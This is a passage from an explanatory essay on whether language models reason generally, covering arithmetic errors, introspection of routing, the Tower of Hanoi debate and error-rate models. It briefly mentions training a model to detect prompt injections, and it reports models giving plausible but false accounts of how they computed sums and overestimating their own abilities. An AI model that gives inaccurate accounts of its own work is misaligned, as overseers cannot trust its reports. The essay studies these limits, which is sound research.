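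The models learned to name the experts they had used and to report other tokens they had given high probability, with little loss of general ability. This ability carried over to longer conversations, and even to questions about the routing for an earlier answer that was itself about routing. The models did not learn to report the leading expert's share of the routing weight.

It is less certain whether the trained models read their routing or reconstruct it. Sometimes the router scores two experts so closely that rounding differences decide between them. In these cases the models usually named one of the two, but did no better than chance at identifying which one the router had chosen. When Geiping artificially changed the routing, the models stayed above chance under most changes, but not when a completely random expert replaced the top one. We would expect both failures if the models work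 out which expert should handle the word. But the second could also occur because a random expert disrupts the processing that the report depends on.

Training can also make a model much better at detecting injections. Singh and colleagues report that a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, which Rivera and Africa (2026) trained for this task, detected 95.5% of injections with no false alarms. They caution that such training may install a mechanism for one task without revealing anything about a general capacity. Such a mechanism could be enough for a developer who wants reliable reports. But explaining how a model computed a sum requires much more than naming an expert or detecting an injection. Training a model to do so would require the correct explanation for each example, and researchers have traced only a few such calculations.

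### How far people are similar

People also give false accounts of their own thinking, which psychologists call confabulation when the speaker does not intend to deceive. The standard reference is *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, which both Singh and colleagues and Geiping cite as evidence that people often make up explanations of their own behaviour. Claude's account of how it added 36 and 59 looks similar, because it is fluent and plausible and nothing in its wording suggests that Claude used a different method.

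The similarity extends to judgements of one's own knowledge. Singh and colleagues cite Asher Koriat's 1997 work on how people judge whether they will remember something. These judgements can come from shallow cues such as familiarity, without access to the memory itself. Claude's "known entity" features fail in a similar way when they respond to a person's familiar name and so allow an invented answer about that person's work.

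The comparison is weaker for arithmetic. People who learned column addition at school learned the steps and the words for them together, and they can usually describe correctly how they did a sum on paper. Claude learned the words from text and developed a separate method for sums it does in a single pass. A better human parallel may be recognising a face or keeping one's balance, which people learn to do without being taught a description of how.

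Studies of people show that self-reports can fail, but they don't show that people lack any special access to their thoughts. In models, the evidence for such access is so far limited to narrow tasks, often after special training. These findings therefore don't justify concluding that people and models introspect equally badly.

A model's report of how it reached an answer is easier to check than a person's, because researchers can record every activation in the network. Singh and colleagues note that a similar dispute, over whether animals monitor their own uncertainty, moved forward only when researchers added neural evidence to the behavioural evidence. For 36 + 59, researchers already have evidence from inside the network, and without it Claude's claim that it carried the 1 would have been easy to believe.

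## What these failures show about general reasoning

A language model can describe column addition correctly and still get a long sum wrong. Whether this is evidence against a general reasoning ability depends on what "general" means, and researchers use the word in at least three senses.

In one sense, a general reasoner applies the same procedure whatever the size of the problem. Column addition, for example, uses the same table of digit sums and the same carrying rule in the third column and the ninetieth. Every model that Google's researchers tested on long sums without code failed this standard. But systems that nobody would call reasoners can easily meet it. Wei's 321-parameter network, which can only multiply binary numbers, did so with numbers hundreds of times longer than those it trained on.

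In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet instead defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its prior knowledge and experience. By this standard, high accuracy on a practised task proves little, because enough training examples can produce it. The amount of training needed matters more. Dziri and colleagues trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems and it still did badly on larger ones, while a child learns long multiplication from an explanation and some exercises.

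Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, in *A Definition of AGI* (2025), judge a system by whether it matches a well-educated adult across the whole range of human cognitive abilities. Exact arithmetic on very long numbers is a small part of one such ability, so a model could fail every 80-digit sum and lose little of its score. The same mistakes are a clear failure by the first standard and a reason for doubt by Chollet's.

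### Sums of any length

A familiar argument holds that language models don't understand addition, because anyone who understands it can add numbers of any length and the models can't. Dziri and colleagues made a similar argument about multiplication in 2023. Bie and colleagues come close to it when they point out that long addition takes only a finite number of simple behaviours, and conclude that models have not found a reliable way to do it.

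The first premise, as stated, is false of people, who lose their place and forget carries. It must allow for such slips, but then low accuracy on long sums is not enough to establish the conclusion. We also need to know whether the models' mistakes are slips.

The evidence is mixed. Errors at borderline carries are roughly independent of one another, so accuracy declines gradually as sums get longer, as it would if the errors were slips. But a person who works from right to left should find a column that adds up to 10 no harder than one that adds up to 14, since both require carrying a 1. The models have particular trouble with borderline columns, which fits the idea that they estimate carries from rough size.

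If language models work out carries by estimating the sum, their method has a limited range even when they make no slips. Getting a carry right across ten consecutive columns whose digits each add up to nine requires an estimate accurate to one part in ten billion. Column addition doesn't need that precision because it tracks only one carry at a time.

A model can solve a problem differently from people and still be competent at it. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, use the term "mechanistic chauvinism" for the assumption that any such difference shows a lack of real competence. In one of their examples, a model that adds with a general algorithm would count as competent however little the algorithm resembled the human one, but a model that relied on a table of memorised sums would not, because it couldn't handle new numbers.

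The approximate rules that researchers have traced in small models fall between a lookup table and a general algorithm, because they cover a limited range of numbers but are used in many tasks. A model that answers directly is therefore competent at short sums, but not at sums of arbitrary length, by Millière and Rathkopf's own standard. Their argument is right about the procedure for long numbers, but it would be too strong as a claim that the model has learned nothing general.

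### What a fair test allows for

In 1965, Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, which is what a speaker knows about a language, from performance, which is what the speaker does with it on a given occasion. For example, people sometimes say "I swimmed" although they know the right form. The psychologist Chaz Firestone argues in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020) that comparisons between people and machines need the same distinction.

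Firestone takes his model from research on infants and animals. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity. But when researchers put on puppet shows for them, they look longer at an object that floats without support than at one that rests on a surface. They seem to know that things fall, but their poor hand control hides this knowledge.

The distinction can also confirm a difference in capacity. A chimpanzee raised among people doesn't learn to speak, perhaps because it has the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore taught sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim, who learned some signs and short phrases but never acquired the syntax. Since Nim failed even when he didn't need to speak, Firestone considers it safer to conclude that chimpanzees lack the capacity for language.

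Millière and Rathkopf adapt the distinction to language models. To avoid assuming that a model "knows" anything, they define competence as the computational capacity to meet a standard under ideal conditions. They describe three kinds of obstacle that can hide this capacity.

A model can fail a test because the task makes an extra demand. Hu and Frank compared two ways of testing grammar. Models often did better when the researchers compared the probabilities of "every child has studied" and "every child have studied" than when they asked the models which sentence was better. The question adds a demand because answering a question about grammar is a separate skill from being sensitive to it.

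Another obstacle is too little computation. A student may fail to solve a problem in their head but solve it at once with pen and paper, and writing out the steps helps a language model in the same way. The remaining obstacle is interference. A small network trained on modular addition can already contain a general method while memorised answers still disrupt its output. Its accuracy on new problems improves once further training removes the memorised answers.

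### With pen and paper

Being unable to write out the working is a good excuse for a wrong answer. Few people could multiply 4267 by 3819 in their heads. If this explains the models' errors, they should do much better when they can write out the steps, and Kreitner and colleagues found that they do for multiplication.

This excuse doesn't cover the mistakes a model still makes after writing out its working. Defenders can look for another, and there is a risk that they will always find one. Millière and Rathkopf limit the search by asking whether the failure comes from the same parts and operations that explain the system's successes. If it does, it reflects a limit of the competence itself. Otherwise, it is weaker evidence about what the system can do.

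By this criterion, only some arithmetic mistakes are excusable. GPT-3.5 added far better when commas regrouped the digits, so the awkward grouping was an outside obstacle. A model that receives the right sum from a calculator and miscopies it has also failed at something other than addition. But a wrong carry in a borderline column reflects a limit of the method itself if the same rough estimate produces the right carries elsewhere. The missing partial products that Balter and colleagues found in written working are also failures of the procedure, since long multiplication consists mostly of listing those products.

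People and models should be judged by the same standard. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) asks whether it is fair to ignore slips when judging what people know about grammar but to count them against a model. The objection is reasonable, although it would also be consistent to count the slips of both. Test conditions often differ as well. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that human participants may get instructions and practice trials while models get neither.

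Bie and colleagues tested only models on long addition. A fair test would also give volunteers the same 100-digit sums, with paper, and compare the number and location of their mistakes with the models'. If people made as many mistakes, the argument from long sums would lose most of its force, even if people and models used different methods.

### Familiar problems, slightly altered

Another way to test whether a model has learned a general procedure is to change a problem it can already solve. A pupil who can give the price of six pencils but not of eight has probably memorised the answer. *GSM-Symbolic*, a 2024 test by Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues, applies this idea to school word problems by changing the numbers or adding an irrelevant clause.

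*Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (Vandeventer, Imrem and Wild, 2026) still cites the large drops in accuracy that followed as evidence against language models. A drop after the numbers change is hard to explain if the model uses a general method and the new numbers are no harder. A drop after an irrelevant clause is added is weaker evidence, because school problems seldom contain spare facts, and so the habit of using every number in the text usually works for pupils as well as models. The tested models date from 2024, so the results don't measure current systems.

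Altering a test can also add a difficulty that the researchers didn't intend. Millière and Rathkopf describe a dispute about letter puzzles, such as working out what MNO should become if ABC becomes ABE. Models had matched or beaten the average person on such puzzles. Lewis and Mitchell then shuffled the alphabet, performance fell, and they concluded that models lack a general capacity for analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions in the new alphabet, which models did badly without the help of a program. A person can look back at the alphabet on the page and barely notice the extra work.

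### Discs and boats

The best-known test with lengthened problems comes from Apple. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, gave models four kinds of puzzle that can grow to any size while the rules stay the same. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another with the help of a third, one disc at a time, and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. To move $N$ discs, the player moves the top $N-1$ out of the way, moves the largest, and puts the others back on top of it. The number of moves is therefore

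$$M_N = 2M_{N-1} + 1 = 2^N - 1$$

In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.

The researchers compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without long reasoning, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, which reasons much less. Each model could use up to 64,000 tokens. The versions without long reasoning did as well or better on easy puzzles, but reasoning helped on harder ones. Beyond a certain puzzle size, nearly every attempt failed, with or without long reasoning. Reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3-mini, also wrote more reasoning as the puzzles grew, then less as the puzzles approached the size at which the models failed, although most had plenty of tokens left.

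Two further results seemed to rule out solution length as the only problem. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect on the Tower of Hanoi with five discs, which takes 31 moves, but failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. When the researchers put the solution algorithm in the prompt, models still failed at about the same puzzle size. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed generalisable problem-solving abilities.

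A reply appeared within days. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, attributes the failures mainly to the design of the test. (Lawsen credits Claude Opus with most of the writing.) The clearest mistake was in River Crossing. With three seats in the boat, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, so the researchers had marked models down for not solving the impossible. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) gives the general condition. With $k$ seats and $N$ pairs, a solution exists only if

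$$k \ge 4 \quad\text{or}\quad N \le 2k - 1$$

Shojaee and colleagues dropped the larger river-crossing puzzles from a revised version of their paper. The puzzle with three pairs and a two-seat boat can be solved in 11 moves, however, so the failure on it still counts.

Lawsen also argues that the models reached their token limit. At about ten tokens per move, a list of moves for 12 discs takes some 41,000 tokens, and one for 13 takes 82,000, which is over the limit. But he concedes that most models failed before nine discs, where the list takes only about 5,000. He attributes this to the models cutting their answers short on purpose, and cites an output in which a model wrote that it would stop to avoid making the answer too long.

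The positions of the mistakes are evidence against the explanation that models stop early to save space. The revised paper reports that, with eight discs, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255. Stopping early would explain missing moves, but not illegal ones. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) later tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two DeepSeek models on the Tower of Hanoi, again with a limit of 64,000 tokens, and found that the limit cut off none of their answers.

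Lawsen's best evidence comes from asking several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, to write a short program that prints the solution for 15 discs rather than list the moves themselves. The models did this with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, although he ran too few trials for firm statistics. Writing out all 32,767 moves would have taken about 328,000 tokens.

Shojaee and colleagues reply that the standard program is probably in the training data, so a model could write it from memory. They compare asking for the program to letting a student use software in an exam on integration by hand. The two findings are compatible, because a model may state a procedure correctly and still carry it out unreliably, just as it can explain column addition and then drop a carry.

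### Sudden collapse or steady errors

Shojaee and colleagues describe the drop in accuracy as a collapse, which suggests that the models reach a point where they can no longer reason. A steady rate of small mistakes would look much the same. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of the eight-disc puzzles. If each of the 255 moves had the same independent chance $q$ of being right, then $q^{255} = 0.182$ and $q$ is about 99.3%, or one mistake in 150 moves. Adding a disc roughly doubles the number of moves, so it roughly squares the accuracy:

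$$P_{N+1} = q\,P_N^2$$

The table shows this formula's predictions at that error rate and at one mistake in 10,000, about the rate implied by GPT-5's long running totals in the tests by Sinha and colleagues.

| Discs | Moves | Predicted accuracy, 1 mistake in 150 | Predicted accuracy, 1 mistake in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 81% | 99.7% |
| 7 | 127 | 43% | 99% |
| 8 | 255 | 18% | 97% |
| 9 | 511 | 3% | 95% |
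| 10 | 1,023 | 0.1% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 0% | 66% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 0% | 4% |

At one mistake in 150 moves, predicted accuracy falls from 43% to 3% between seven and nine discs, although nothing about the model has changed. The abrupt drop is therefore no sign of a special limit. It also moves as models improve, because a tenfold lower error rate adds about three discs. (GPT-5's rate comes from adding numbers, and may not carry over to moving discs.)

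The revised paper reports that DeepSeek-R1 still failed with eight or more discs when the researchers removed random sampling, so that the model always output its most likely token. They take this as evidence that the collapse doesn't come from chance errors in long outputs. But a model can make mistakes without random sampling, and if repeated attempts produce nearly the same output, accuracy at each size will be close to either 0% or 100%, so it will drop sharply at the first size where the model fails.

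A fixed error rate per move doesn't explain all of these failures, though. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 moves in a ten-disc Tower of Hanoi before its first mistake, but fewer than 50 in a twelve-disc one. If it had followed the same procedure with the same error rate, the first mistake should have come at about the same point in both, apart from chance. Length also can't explain failures on a River Crossing puzzle that takes only 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that larger versions of that puzzle are rare on the web, which would make success depend on familiarity.

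The study's most telling result is that supplying the algorithm made no meaningful difference. In the Tower of Hanoi, the models may already have known the method, so Shojaee and colleagues repeated the experiment with Checker Jumping, a less familiar puzzle in which red and blue checkers swap sides. Models began to fail with four checkers of each colour, which takes only 24 moves, and the algorithm again did not meaningfully help. This matters most under Chollet's definition, because being told a method is the easiest way to acquire a skill. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better.

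### Noticing a mistake

*BeyondBench* (2025) follows a small model, Qwen3-4B, through a seven-disc Tower of Hanoi without long reasoning. The first 22 moves are correct. The next one puts disc 5 on top of the smaller disc 3. The model then writes 40 more moves, many of them impossible, and ends at move 63 by announcing that all the discs have arrived. Seven discs need at least 127 moves. (Six need 63.)

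Some researchers consider this kind of failure more serious than the wrong move itself, because a reasoner should notice when its reasoning has gone wrong. Liu and colleagues call metacognition, the ability to monitor and regulate one's own thinking, a foundational part of intelligence. They report that many researchers think current AI systems lack it.

Noticing mistakes certainly matters for long tasks. Suppose a model makes a mistake at a share $\epsilon$ of its steps and immediately catches and repairs a share $d$ of those mistakes. It completes $n$ steps with probability

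$$\bigl(1 - \epsilon(1-d)\bigr)^n$$

A model that makes a mistake on 1% of steps has a 37% chance of completing a hundred steps correctly. If it repairs nine in ten of its mistakes, that chance rises to 90%, the same as if it had made a tenth as many.

It is less clear how well models correct their own reasoning. Liu and colleagues cite analyses in which reflective passages in a model's working were associated with higher accuracy. They also cite one in which flawed reflection reinforced earlier errors, and another in which long working made models more accurate but worse at judging their own answers. Shojaee and colleagues found that self-correction in Claude 3.7 Sonnet varied with the difficulty of the puzzle. On easy puzzles, the model often found the solution but then kept exploring wrong ones. On medium puzzles, it often reached the right solution after several wrong ones, and on hard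 puzzles it tended to stick with an early wrong answer.

Some forms of self-knowledge are recent. Cash and Oppenheimer, whom Liu and colleagues cite, found that GPT-5 could report about as well as people can how much weight it gave to different factors in a decision, and that GPT-4o could not. Other work in the review found that a model can contain information about whether it will succeed without using it.

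The argument's standard is too strict if noticing a mistake means observing one's own internal states. People usually check a sum by redoing it or by subtracting one of the numbers from the result, and a model can do the same in writing whether or not it can introspect. To notice its mistake, Qwen3-4B needed only to compare its 23rd move with the rules in the prompt.

A model can also reason well while misjudging its own abilities. GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra greatly overestimated how many open conjectures it could settle, but its nine computer-checked proofs are still valid. A proof checker can compensate for this poor judgement by verifying the model's proofs. Where no checker exists, someone else has to find the mistakes.

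### Hard theorems and easy sums

The main evidence on the other side comes from advanced mathematics. Bie and colleagues acknowledge in their study of addition errors that systems from Google and OpenAI have won medals in international competitions, and that mathematicians, including Fields medallists, use language models to work on open problems. Later, in September 2026, the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% (42 of 43 problems) on the corrected set of FrontierMath Tier 4, a test of research-level mathematics.

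In October, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warns that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors, and mathematicians outside the company have not yet verified the collection.

Bie and colleagues point out that in people, arithmetic and advanced mathematics are related and come in a fixed order. Someone who can prove a new theorem can almost certainly add. Several differences help explain why this order does not hold in models, including the test conditions. A proof consists of written working, while Bie and colleagues asked for just the answer, so part of the contrast is between a model that could write out its working and one that could not.

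A second difference between research and exact arithmetic is what counts as success. A model that proves nine of 87 conjectures will impress mathematicians, but a calculator that gets nine of 87 sums right is useless, because users need every answer to be correct. Mistakes are also easier to recover from in research. A mathematician or a proof checker can reject a faulty step, and the model can try another route. In a 100-digit sum, one wrong digit makes the answer wrong, and nothing later in the sum reveals the error.

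Developers also have good reason to train models on mathematics problems with checkable answers and little reason to train them on 100-digit sums, which a calculator does perfectly. This helps explain why models can become good at advanced mathematics before they can reliably add long numbers. People learn arithmetic first because schools teach it first and later work depends on it, whereas a language model learns from texts of every level at once.

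A model's success at a hard task doesn't prove that it can do easier ones in the same field, although we can normally infer this about people. A model that proves a theorem may still total an invoice incorrectly, and that mistake is no reason to doubt the proof if a computer has checked it. This pattern is older than today's chatbots. In 2020, Firestone mentioned machines that solved college-level mathematics problems but failed on 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1.

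Bie and colleagues conclude more broadly that the models are "neither strictly human-like nor purely compositional". A purely compositional model would build complex behaviour from simple operations, as long addition builds a sum from columns. But some models add certain longer numbers better than shorter ones, which a chain of identical column steps would not do. Bie and colleagues say the failures depend on design choices such as splitting text into tokens and writing from left to right.

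This description fits the evidence well for direct answers to sums, but less well for everything models do. Llama 3.1 8B reuses its addition neurons for calendar questions, and GPT-5 can keep very long running totals when it reasons. Models do seem to combine simple operations into larger ones, but how reliably they do it depends on details that wouldn't matter to a person, such as whether a number's length is a multiple of three.

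### The case that sceptics can still make

Some sceptics think the limits are permanent. Vandeventer and colleagues argue that language is unsuited to quantitative reasoning, because any description of data leaves something out and no model can recover what is missing. All three are at the company Duo Dimensio and propose a rival kind of model trained directly on numerical records, so they have an interest in the outcome.

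Their central result is a bound from information theory. Suppose a question about some data has $m$ possible answers, and a written description of the data leaves $\eta$ bits of uncertainty about the right one. Then any model that sees only the description gives a wrong answer with probability

$$P(\text{error}) \;\ge\; \frac{\eta - 1}{\log_2(m-1)}$$

If a summary leaves 1,000 answers equally likely, $\eta$ is about 10 bits and every model, however large, must be wrong at least 90% of the time. This bound is mathematically sound, but it doesn't explain the failures in arithmetic. The prompt 4567 + 5433 contains everything needed to find the answer, so $\eta$ is zero and the bound doesn't rule out a correct answer. The same is true of the Tower of Hanoi. Vandeventer and colleagues accept that putting the data in the prompt works for small tasks, but object that large records don't fit and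 that the model's learned patterns still come from prose. The theorem doesn't address either objection.

A more durable kind of scepticism accepts that models reason but doubts that anyone can predict where their reasoning will fail. Bie and colleagues come closest to this view. They expect that tools or extra training can fix long addition, but they regard it as one example of weaknesses that nobody can fully anticipate. They argue that correcting these one at a time is not a promising route to reliable general-purpose systems. When a person has understood a rule, we can expect them to apply it to a longer case and to notice when they are lost. Calculators, proof checkers and human reviewers often have to provide that assurance for models, and each new kind of task may need a new check. A higher average score doesn't resolve this concern, because it gives little indication of where the remaining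 mistakes are.

Defenders can reply that people also rely on paper, bookkeeping rules and colleagues who check their work to be exact. They can add that error rates keep falling, and that if a model made one mistake in a million steps, it would hardly matter whether it followed a rule or approximated one. This is a good reply for tasks on which researchers have measured the error rate. It is weaker for unfamiliar tasks, because models' performance depends on wording, tokens and familiarity, which is reason to doubt that a low error rate on one task will carry over to the next.

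Researchers could test this directly by explaining a newly invented procedure to a current model, allowing written working but no tools, and varying the number of steps from ten to several thousand. If the error rate per step stayed level as the task grew, and was no higher than on familiar procedures, the model would be following the rule in the sense that sceptics demand. If the rate rose, or if the model carried on without detecting an illegal step, sceptics would have a much better argument than the one from long sums. The Checker Jumping experiment had roughly this form, but it used models from 2025 and a puzzle that was already on the web.
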